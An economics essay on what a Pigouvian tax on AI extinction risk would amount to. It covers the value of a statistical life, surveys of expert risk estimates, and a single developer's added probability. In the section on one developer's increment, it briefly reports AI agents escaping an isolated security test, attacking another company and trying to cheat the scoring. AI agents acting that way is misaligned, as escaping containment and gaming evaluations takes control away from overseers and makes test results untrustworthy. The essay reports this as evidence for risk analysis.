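# How large a Pigouvian charge on AI extinction risk would be

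## What a charge on extinction risk is

A Pigouvian charge is a payment that a government collects from whoever carries on a harmful activity, equal to the harm that the activity can be expected to do to other people. Economists usually discuss such charges in connection with smoke, carbon dioxide or traffic. The same arithmetic applies to a developer of artificial intelligence whose work adds something to the probability that humanity dies out, and it fits on one line: one added chance in a million, times 8.3 billion people, times $10 million for each life, is about $83 billion. The $10 million is roughly the figure that United States agencies use when they weigh safety rules against their cost, according to the economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

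The charge is based on the idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision that produced it. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, gives an AI example: OpenAI sells a customer a product that may harm a third party, and the price leaves out that risk. Arthur Pigou described the general problem in 1920, with factory smoke among his examples. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) presents his remedy as a tax that makes producers count the social cost. Ideally, the rate equals the marginal external cost, the harm that one more unit of the activity does to outsiders.

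Suppose a brickworks can fire up to five kilns a day. The first earns its owner $100, the next $80, then $60, $40 and $20, while the smoke from each kiln costs the neighbours $50 in washing and doctors' bills. With no charge, the owner fires all five, earns $300 and does $250 of harm, so the town as a whole is $50 better off. With a charge of $50 a kiln, the last two would lose money, so the owner fires only three. These earn $240 before the charge and do $150 of harm, which raises the town's gain to $90. Officials need to know only the cost of the smoke to set the charge, because the owner compares it with what each kiln earns.

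Suppose the owner can now buy a filter that costs $20 a kiln and stops four-fifths of the smoke. If the charge depends on the amount of smoke, the filter cuts the charge to $10 a kiln and pays for itself. The owner then fires four kilns, and the town gains $160. A flat levy on each kiln would have given the owner no reason to buy the filter. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, finds this fault in the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government indemnity. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so the fee could influence the size of the plant an operator designed, but hardly how carefully the operator ran it.

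Smoke does damage every day, whereas extinction either happens or does not. Expected harm, the probability of a loss times its size, makes the two comparable. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers a case in which deploying a system carries a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, although the actual loss would be either zero or $1 trillion. With 8.3 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,300 expected deaths, or $10 of expected harm per person if each life is valued at $10 million.

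### The formula and its terms

In symbols, the charge is

T = Δp × L

where T is the payment, Δp is the probability increment (the amount by which one developer's action raises the probability of human extinction) and L is the extinction loss, the money value assigned to extinction itself. With the round figures above, L is $83 quadrillion. Dividing it by a million gives the charge rate, $83 billion for each added chance in a million.

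Estimating Δp requires naming an action, such as a training run or a release, and saying what would have happened without it. If a rival would have built the same system a month later, the risk added by the action may be much smaller than the risk posed by the system. Weil thinks this makes a tax on AI risk much harder to run than a carbon tax, because it is fairly clear how much a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk but unclear how much a particular decision at an AI company adds to AI risk. He prefers liability for that reason, but concedes that any programme for reducing AI risk rests, at least implicitly, on an estimate of how large the risk is. Trout would get the estimate by regularly surveying experts and developers, and paying for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Under certain assumptions, this scheme, called the Bayesian Truth Serum,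 makes answering honestly the best strategy. Developers would still have a motive to understate the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when the government calculates that developer's fee.

Setting L instead requires deciding how many people count and what value V to put on each of them. V is the value of a statistical life, which is the total people pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. It can be the same for everybody or vary with national income. If people who would otherwise have lived later also count, L needs another term for them and a discount rate, which is the percentage by which a cost's present value falls for each year it is delayed.

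The formula does not include the developer's revenue. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) instead proposes T = RM, where R is revenue and M is the system's degree of misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1. This has the advantage that the tax can never exceed the company's revenue. But a laboratory that trained a very dangerous system and sold nothing would owe nothing, and the developers of two equally dangerous systems would owe different amounts if one system sold better. Under T = Δp × L, both developers would owe the same amount, which could exceed either one's revenue.

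### Charging before the harm

The law usually deals with dangerous activities after they cause harm, when the injured person sues and collects damages. Extinction would leave no plaintiff, defendant or court, so a payment owed only after the harm could never be collected.

Compensation can become impossible in disasters much smaller than extinction. Weil told AXRP that some harms are "practically non-compensable", including any disaster that stops the legal system from working or causes damages no company could pay. He said current insurance policies top out at about $10 billion, which covers a thousand deaths at $10 million a life. The abstract of his longer article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, places most of the expected harm from AI in scenarios where compensation is not feasible. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay an award judgment-proof,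 and Trout describes existential risk as an extreme case because governments are judgment-proof too. A state that insures nuclear plants or terrorism losses expects to survive to pay the claims, which it could not do after extinction.

A charge in advance avoids this, and the idea is older than the debate about AI. In 2012 research groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between mammals, and the US government later commissioned a study of the risks and benefits of such work. The study put numbers on the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed to make use of that asymmetry. A body commissioned by the state would estimate the expected harm of an experiment and convert it into money with statistical-life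 values, and the laboratory would pay that sum before starting. Those who fund the research could then compare its scientific merit with its full cost, as they already do with salaries and equipment. (They also considered compulsory liability insurance, but a global pandemic would bankrupt the insurers.)

Because the charge is paid up front, nobody has to prove afterwards who caused what. Proving this can be impossible even after an ordinary accident. In 2007, badly maintained drains at Pirbright in England led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Farquhar and colleagues recount that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show negligence by any specific party, so farmers, consumers and the government bore the cost.

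The payment must also fall due early enough to be enforced. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* objects to taxing a dangerous system's calls to computing services because it is unclear who could make such a system pay once it is running. This objection is much weaker against a fee that the developer owes while people still control the decision. Trout would charge for each training run above a threshold of computing power. Such a charge matters only because a developer who expects to pay it has a reason to act differently, since the money collected cannot compensate anyone for extinction.

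### The developers' own stake

AI developers would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. Weil argues in the interview that this is not enough, because the loss a developer feels from its own destruction is smaller than the harm of killing eight billion people and losing all future civilisation.

If a company has a million staff and shareholders, probably a generous figure for a laboratory, and each life is valued at $10 million, then one added chance in a million of extinction has an expected cost of $10 million to those people and $83 billion to everyone. The company's own people therefore bear about 0.012 percent of the harm, and a strict Pigouvian charge, which covers only the harm to others, would be lower by that percentage. For an executive who values her life at ten times the usual figure, the added chance amounts to an expected loss of $100, so fear for her own life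 will not change a decision that is likely to earn her a bonus.

She may also care about strangers, and the externality shrinks to the extent that she acts on that concern. It is less clear how far a company can act on such concern. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argues in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that firms and states capture much of the upside of a frontier technology but bear only a fraction of the downside, and that competition rewards capability more than safety. He adds that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Customers don't correct the problem either, because although they are among those at risk, one subscription changes the danger so little that no one has a selfish reason to cancel it.

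### Charge, spending and revenue

The $83 billion is a price for adding risk, not an estimate of how much society should spend on making AI safer or how much a tax would raise.

Jones studies the spending question. He starts from the same $10 million and observes that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would then be worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. That is still not the amount to spend, because spending may not work. In his model the best share of income s to devote to reducing the risk satisfies

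s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. He takes 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ as plausible low figures, and about 180 for v ($10 million over $56,000). Multiplied together they give 1.8 percent. His full model, in which money can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, gives 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. There are also cases in which the right amount is zero, mostly those with a low risk and no effective way of lowering it.

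The charge does not depend on η. A developer who added a full percentage point of risk would owe $830 trillion at the rate above, whether or not anyone knew how to make the system safer. That sum is not a safety budget, but the charge does affect safety spending, because a developer facing it will buy any precaution that costs less than it saves. Removing one chance in ten million saves $8.3 billion, so a measure that does it for $1 billion is worth buying. How much the developer spends on precautions depends on which ones exist and what they cost.

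Revenue equals the rate times the risk that remains after developers respond to the charge. The brickworks paid $150 a day before the owner bought the filter and $40 afterwards, though the rate on smoke stayed the same. If the charge leads a developer to cancel a dangerous training run, it has fully succeeded, even though it raises no money from that run. How a government spends any revenue is a separate choice, and Trout would put some of it into safety research.

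### AI taxes under discussion

No government levies such a charge. Faivre and Cen list the AI taxes that legislatures, companies and economists had proposed or passed by mid-2026, and none has a rate based on the probability of extinction. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Mark Kelly proposed a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment, with contributions from technology firms, and Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax with data centres' energy use in mind. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data-centre electricity. Economists have suggested taxes on computing power and on tokens, the units of text AI companies use to meter their services. One academic proposal is explicitly Pigouvian, but it would price the consumer spending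 lost when firms replace workers with AI. *Why we should tax AI*, in IPS Journal, is also about work and public revenue, and notes that about 85 percent of US federal revenue comes from taxing people and their work.

Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI firms leave out of their decisions. They call its probability and expected harm inherently speculative, and they suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the dangers of very large models. Such taxes would fall on the firms that gain most from these models. As Faivre and Cen acknowledge, they would not price the risk, since a careful company and a reckless one with equal profits would pay the same.

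They also doubt that every harm should have a price. A tax on discrimination or the loss of privacy may suggest that some violation is acceptable if the firm pays. They have a related worry about irreversible harms, including unsafe AI development. A firm may treat the tax as a moral licence to carry on rather than a signal to change. But agencies price small risks of death whenever they decide how much safety to require, and most people would not call that a licence to kill. Charging for a risk also doesn't oblige a government to permit it. The government could forbid any training run above a set level of danger and charge for the risk that remains below it.

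## The value of a statistical life

Agencies that price small risks of death multiply the number of deaths they expect a rule to prevent by V, the value of a statistical life. To see where V comes from, take 10,000 people who each run a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year from something in their water, and suppose each would pay $1,000 for a filter that removes the risk. Without filters, one of them would die on average. The group would therefore pay 10,000 × $1,000, or $10 million, to prevent one expected death. The same figure comes from dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk:

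V = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

Nobody in the example has put a price on a life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a similar example, with 100,000 people paying $100 each, and warns that the $10 million total is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. EPA (2016) planned to replace the "often-misunderstood" name once it had updated its estimate, but it still uses the name and the same estimate, adjusted for inflation.

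Economic theory gives a rough idea of what V should depend on. Let c be what a person consumes in a lifetime, u(c) the well-being that this consumption brings, and u′(c) the extra well-being from one more dollar. For someone who faces only a small risk and gets nothing from money left behind at death,

V ≈ u(c) ÷ u′(c)

The numerator is what the person would lose by dying, and the denominator is what they give up with each dollar spent on safety. V rises with income because a richer person has more to lose and misses each dollar less.

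### Measuring V from wages

Dangerous jobs often pay more than safe ones that need the same skills. If one job kills one more worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more, the people who take it accept $1,000 for that risk, which again puts V at $10 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists fit an equation to data on thousands of workers:

hourly wage = a + b × (deaths per 100,000 workers a year) + effects of schooling, age, region and so on

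If b is five cents, a worker who works 2,000 hours a year earns an extra $100 a year for an added risk of 1 in 100,000, so V is $10 million.

Kniesner, Viscusi, Woock and Ziliak (2012), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, followed the same American men from 1993 to 2001 and matched each man's industry and occupation with a federal count of deaths at work. A very able worker can have both higher pay and a safer job, so comparing different workers may hide the extra pay for danger. Comparing each man with himself in other years removes the effect of ability and other traits that stay constant. The resulting estimates of the value of a statistical life were $4 million to $10 million in 2001 dollars, or roughly $7 million to $18 million at 2025 prices.

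The method assumes that workers know the risks. If roofers believe their trade is half as dangerous as it is, they demand half the premium, and the calculation gives half the true V. If they overestimate the danger, V comes out too high. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than most people do.

Publication bias is potentially a bigger problem. A researcher who finds that dangerous jobs pay the same as safer ones, or less, may suspect an error and never publish, so the published average is too high. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life Exaggerated?*, calculated that correcting for this bias lowers the average from wage studies by 70 to 80 percent, which would reduce a V of $10 million to $2 million or $3 million. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, also drew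 on analyses that correct for publication bias but settled on $9.6 million for the United States. They preferred studies that use the federal count of workplace deaths, which is more accurate than the older risk data. The size of the correction to V therefore depends a good deal on which wage studies one trusts.

### Measuring V from surveys

Surveys can include people without jobs and ask about risks that employers don't pay workers to take. Krupnick and colleagues (2002) asked 930 residents of Hamilton, Ontario, aged 40 to 75, what they would pay for a product that lowered their chance of dying over the next ten years. The answers implied a V between about 1.2 million and 3.8 million Canadian dollars at 1999 prices.

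The low figure came from a risk reduction of 5 in 1,000 and the high one from a reduction of 1 in 1,000. People should pay nearly five times as much for a reduction five times as large, but in Hamilton they offered only about 1.6 times as much. Many such surveys show this insensitivity to the size of the reduction, so the researcher's choice of reduction partly determines V. The respondents also knew they would not have to pay.

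The two methods tend to produce different estimates. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists the 26 estimates behind the agency's figure, which range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars. The 21 wage estimates average $11.7 million, and the five survey estimates average $6.2 million. All 26 date from 1974 to 1991, before the federal count of workplace deaths began, and EPA concedes that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error. Much newer evidence is available in an OECD review of 277 studies from 49 countries, which Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) cite in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*.

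### Official values

US agencies calculate V because an executive order requires an economic analysis of important rules. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025. The department started from $9.1 million in 2012 and has since adjusted the figure for changes in prices and real incomes. In its 2013 guidance, it also asked analysts to test values of $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Scaling those values in proportion to the current figure gives a range of $8.1 million to $20.1 million.

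The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million for deaths in 2026 (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). Its low and high values come from a review of published studies, adjusted for prices and incomes. EPA fits a distribution to its 26 estimates and uses the mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. About 90% of the distribution lies between $1.7 million and $24.6 million. The OECD recommended $3.6 million for the European Union in its 2012 book *Mortality Risk Valuation in Environment, Health and Transport Policies*.

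| Source | Central value | Range | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | $8.1–20.1 million (scaled from 2013) | 2025 |
| HHS (Kearsley) | $14.1 million | $6.6–21.5 million | 2025 |
| EPA | $10.7 million | $1.7–24.6 million (middle 90 percent of curve) | 2022 |
| OECD, for the EU | $3.6 million | $1.8–5.4 million | 2005 |

The figures differ partly because they are for different years. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2022, the year of EPA's prices, was $12.5 million, and American inflation alone would raise the European figure to about $6 million by 2025. Part of the remaining difference comes from method, since the OECD relied on surveys and the American agencies rely mostly on wages. All three American figures are above the round $10 million that Jones uses.

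### EPA in 2026

An official V has no effect unless the agency also estimates how many deaths to multiply it by. In its January 2026 analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". The uncertainties it listed included the effect of low concentrations on death rates, the valuation of deaths and the choice of discount rate. EPA said it would keep estimating emissions in tonnes, but wouldn't value their effects until it trusted its models enough to do so.

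EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied to critics that the agency would still consider lives saved when it set limits (ABC News, 2026). W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method four decades ago, told Carrier Management (2026) that a zero value for expected lives saved was unprecedented. By May the agency had left health effects out of several more decisions, including the repeal of greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and changes to mercury standards for coal plants, according to Haggag's *EPA's many rollbacks of pollution protections ignore the value of lives saved* (2026), written for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), an opinion piece in Mother Jones, says that EPA no longer estimates the number of lives saved at all, which contradicts Zeldin's assurance.

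In September EPA repealed carbon limits on power plants. It put the saving to business at $370 million and gave no figure for public health, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Revokes Limits on Power Plants’ Climate Pollution* (2026). The previous administration had expected the limits to prevent 1,200 deaths in 2035. At EPA's own value of $10.7 million per statistical life, preventing those deaths would be worth $12.8 billion in that year. EPA has stopped making this kind of estimate, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* has since put the added harm from air pollution at about $780 billion for the repeal of the vehicle and power-plant standards together.

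Hubbell and Krupnick point out that EPA had published ranges and probability distributions for decades, so it had never hidden the uncertainty. They also note that the turbine analysis spends only six lines on uncertainty about costs, which the agency still counted. This seems the stronger argument, because a wide range around a large number is a poor reason to count it as zero. An agency that treated uncertain harms as zero would also charge AI developers nothing for extinction risk, because epidemiologists have measured the effect of soot on death rates far better than anyone has measured the effect of a training run on human survival.

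EPA has not withdrawn its $10.7 million, however, and the Department of Transportation and HHS both updated their values in March 2026.

### Does public spending follow V?

A sceptic may say that V is a bureaucratic yardstick that officials apply on paper and ignore when they spend money. There is good evidence that they do ignore it when spending. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected the costs of 587 American measures. The median medical treatment cost $19,000 per year of life saved, and the median control on toxic substances cost $2.8 million. A government that used one value consistently would have moved money from the expensive measures to any cheaper ones it had not yet fully carried out. The law is partly responsible, since it often bars agencies from basing decisions on a comparison of costs and benefits, as Hubbell and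 Krupnick acknowledge.

V is the most that a protection is worth, per life saved, to the people it protects. If a hospital saves a life for $50,000, that doesn't mean the patient's life was worth only $50,000. Spending conflicts with V only when a government refuses a protection that costs less than V per life saved, or buys one that costs more. Even then, the conflict is evidence about the government rather than about V, which is estimated from the pay workers accept for taking risks and the amounts survey respondents offer to reduce them.

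A developer might still complain of unequal treatment if a state charged it $14 million for each expected death while rejecting road repairs that would save lives for $2 million each. That is a fair complaint about the state, and the state could resolve it by repairing the roads. The harm that the charge is meant to measure would be the same whether or not it did.

### Carrying V to other countries

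Most people live in countries where few economists have measured V. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, looked for studies in 172 countries that had been poor or middle-income at some time in the previous 20 years and found 26. Analysts therefore usually start from an American value and adjust it for income:

V(country) = V(US) × (income in country ÷ income in US)^ε

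The exponent ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which V rises when income rises by 1 percent. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe start from a V of $9.4 million and an American income of $57,900 per person. Consider a country with a tenth of that income, $5,790. At an elasticity of 1, V also falls to a tenth:

$9.4 million × 0.1 = $940,000

At 1.5, a value they recommend for one of their standard tests, it falls much further:

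$9.4 million × 0.1^1.5 = $297,000

The first figure equals 162 years of income per person, the same multiple as in the United States, and the second only 51. An elasticity above 1 means that poorer people give up a smaller share of their income for the same reduction in risk, which is plausible where most income goes on food and shelter. The choice of elasticity matters even more in a country with a fiftieth of American income, where V is $188,000 at an elasticity of 1 and about $27,000 at 1.5.

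Viscusi and Masterman estimated that the income elasticity of V is 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. They put the average V at $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones.

American agencies also adjust V for income growth over time. HHS assumes an elasticity of 1, so its V grows with expected earnings, from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035. EPA has used elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0. But EPA does not adjust V for income differences among Americans alive today, and in *Mortality Risk Valuation* it tells analysts to use one value whatever the income of the people affected. Scaling V across countries therefore applies an income adjustment to foreigners that EPA does not apply among Americans.

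### Lower values for poorer people

Many people find income scaling offensive because it values lives unequally even though everyone who dies loses everything. In the example above, a death in the poorer country counts for a tenth as much as an American's at an elasticity of 1, and about a thirtieth as much at 1.5. A charge on this basis would also make it cheaper to endanger the poor than the rich.

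Economists who defend the practice reply that the figure measures people's own trade-offs, not their worth. At an elasticity of 1, someone in the poorer country would pay $94 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, while an American would pay $940. If the poorer country's government used the American value and taxed each citizen $940 for that protection, it would make them worse off by their own judgement, because they would rather spend the money on food or school fees.

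This reply is convincing when the same people face the risk and pay for the protection, as with a clean-water programme funded by local taxes, but much less so when a company abroad creates the risk and keeps the profit. The $94 is then low because the person at risk has little money, and using American values would cost that person nothing. A Pigouvian charge also goes to a treasury, so the person may never receive any of it, even if $94 would be about enough to compensate them for so small a risk.

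Economists can correct for this with distributional weights, which count a dollar as worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. If a dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, the $940,000 becomes $9.4 million, the same as the American figure. With an elasticity of 1, these weights cancel the income scaling and give everyone the same value. The choice between scaling values by income and using one value for everyone therefore depends largely on whether a charge should measure harm in dollars or in well-being. The White House budget office allowed such weights in its 2023 guidance, Circular A-4. Viscusi advised against them in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, and the Trump administration rescinded the guidance in January 2025.

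### The value of a year of life

V is the same for a child and a 90-year-old, so some analysts prefer to count the years of life lost. HHS bases its value per life-year on a person aged 40, the average age in the studies it uses, who can expect to live another 40.7 years. Discounted at 3 percent a year, those years count as 23.1, and $14.1 million divided by 23.1 is about $611,000 per life-year. At 7 percent they count as 13.7, and a life-year is worth $1.03 million.

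Multiplying the value of a discounted life-year by the number of discounted years a person has left gives a separate V for each age. At a 3 percent discount rate, a child with 70 years to live has 29.1 discounted years, worth $17.8 million, while a 70-year-old with 15 years left has 11.9, worth $7.3 million. At 7 percent, V is $14.6 million for the child and $9.4 million for the 70-year-old. The gap is narrower because the higher rate gives little weight to the child's distant years.

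The method assumes that every discounted year is worth the same to everybody, and the evidence for that is weak. In Hamilton, willingness to pay did not change significantly until about age 70. Some wage studies find that V rises until middle age and then falls, while others find that it keeps rising. EPA recommends no adjustment for age and reports an ethical worry that adjusting implies support for protecting some people less than others. When the agency tried a lower value for older people in 2002, opponents attacked the "senior death discount", and the agency dropped the lower value the next year.

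The Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled V for children in 2024 but withdrew that guidance in February 2026, citing Viscusi's comment that there was "no sound rationale" for it (Federal Register, 2026).

Governments disagree even more about the value of a year of life than about V. The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public projects, values a year in full health at £70,000. The comparable HHS figure is $726,000 at a 3 percent discount rate. Adjusting for age matters less for extinction than for air pollution, which kills mainly the old. Extinction would kill people of every age, so the higher values for the young and the lower values for the old would largely cancel.

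## The probability added by one developer

The charge also depends on Δp, the probability of extinction that a developer's model adds. Most published figures for the danger of AI instead give the total risk, the probability that AI of any kind, from any developer, ends humanity. The 1 percent that Jones uses is a total of this kind. Suppose the total risk with five developers at work is 10 percent, and it would be 9.9 percent if one of them cancelled a certain model. That model's Δp is 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 chances in a million, and the charge is $83 trillion.

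Dividing the total equally would assign 2 percentage points to each developer. That share covers everything the developer has done and will do, so it is a poor guide to any one decision. If a developer had to pay for the full 2 points whether or not it cancelled the new model, the charge would give it no reason to cancel.

Training a model and releasing it are separate decisions, and each has its own effect on the probability of extinction. The effect of release is only what it adds once the model exists, so a charge on release alone would miss accidents inside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated security test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. About 700 of them took part, mainly to find out how the scoring worked and how to cheat it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

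### Estimates of the total risk

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its best-known question is how likely progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues. It drew press coverage as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) later published it in a journal. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 researchers, heard from about 10 percent and analysed 1,580 responses.

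In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The participants included superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel about a different outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

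| Respondents | Outcome | By when | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | No date | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | No date | 10% | 18.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | – |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% | – |
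| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% | – |

The outcomes matter because L is the loss if everyone dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a catastrophe could kill billions, or bring down civilisation, and still leave survivors. At $10 million a life, the death of a tenth of humanity is a loss of $8.3 quadrillion, a tenth of L. Permanent disempowerment might kill nobody, and V can't be used to price it. If half of the 18.3 percent represents disempowerment without mass death, only about 9 percent is left for extinction. AI Impacts did not ask respondents to separate the two, so nobody knows the right split.

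Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues separately asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outdo people at every task, and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9 percent, well below the 16.2 percent on the direct question, even though the assumption should, if anything, have raised it.

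Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The latest round had a response rate of about 10 percent, so it could also be skewed, though not necessarily towards alarm. Portfolio notes that it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which the survey recruits.

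Some of those researchers have given high figures in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade is above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about half, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no period. The same article relays a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a joint slowdown.

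These figures cover different periods and conditions, so averaging them would be a mistake. The people who gave them are also not a fair sample of their colleagues. Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that has acknowledged, both on its own site and to SMARTmania's readers, that it approached people it knew and that safety teams are overrepresented. Others decline to be precise. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a statement in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, thinks 10 percent within a decade is not unreasonable but adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

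Asking language models doesn't help estimate the risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the AI Impacts question to 241 models and got a median of 10 percent, with much closer agreement than among researchers. But 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written.

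### From a total to an increment

None of these questions concerns a single developer. The 2026 panel comes closest, because it gave separate forecasts for two speeds of progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The median forecasts for 2100 differ by 8 percentage points. Suppose that a training run makes the rapid scenario 1 percentage point more likely and the slow one 1 point less likely. The run then adds

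0.01 × (10% − 2%) = 0.08%

or 800 chances in a million of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. If one such catastrophe in ten killed everyone, the increment for extinction would be 80 in a million and the charge $6.6 trillion.

The 1 point and the one in ten are only illustrations. The method also assumes that speed causes the whole difference between the two forecasts, although a world with rapid progress may differ from a slow one in other ways. Still, a regulator is more likely to be able to estimate how much one training run speeds up the field than to estimate the run's effect on extinction risk directly.

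### Why the charge uses the mean

A regulator will never know the increment exactly. Expected harm is proportional to it, so the right figure is the average of the possible increments, each weighted by the regulator's credence (degree of belief) in it:

T = (q₁ × Δp₁ + q₂ × Δp₂ + …) × L

where q₁ is the credence that the increment is Δp₁, and so on. Suppose a regulator is 99 percent sure that a training run adds nothing but has a 1 percent credence that it adds 10 percentage points. The median increment is zero, and a charge based on it would be zero as well. The mean is 0.01 × 10% = 0.1%, which makes the charge $83 trillion. Fire insurers reason in the same way. The median house never burns down, but an insurer that set premiums by the median loss would charge nothing and go bankrupt.

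A regulator must also decide how to combine the opinions of many experts. In the 2023 survey the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, which is why the mean was more than three times the median. The plain mean treats every respondent as equally likely to be right. A regulator who distrusts the extreme answers can give them less weight, but should still use the weighted mean. If one expert says 0.1 percent and another says 50 percent, equal weights give a mean of about 25 percent. Giving the first expert nine times as much weight lowers it to 5.1 percent, which is still about fifty times that expert's own figure.

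A developer may fairly object that the charge then rests on the number with the least evidence behind it. If the regulator's 1 percent credence had been 0.1 percent, the charge would have been a tenth as large, and it is hard to think of an observation that would settle which credence is reasonable. The median isn't a way out, however, because it ignores any danger that the regulator thinks less likely than not, however great. (Physicists assessing particle colliders have relied on upper bounds, which are not estimates of the probability.)

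### Two developers in a race

Suppose developers A and B have equal models ready or nearly ready. Either model alone would add a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, an expected harm of $83 billion. Both together would add no more risk than one, because they share the same flaw. One developer alone in the market would earn $60 billion, while two would earn $30 billion each. Leaving aside what users gain, the world would be better off with neither model.

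Developer A tells the regulator that it adds almost no extinction probability, because developer B would release an equal model three months later if A held back. B replies that it adds none, because A's model is coming anyway. Each is right about the other's plans, so both release their models and almost all of the $83 billion goes uncharged.

If the flaw is fatal, A's release brings extinction forward by three months. At HHS's value of $611,000 for a year of life, 8,300 expected deaths three months early cost about $1.3 billion. If another three months of safety work would have removed a twentieth of the danger, A owes a further $4.2 billion. A still releases, because it earns $30 billion.

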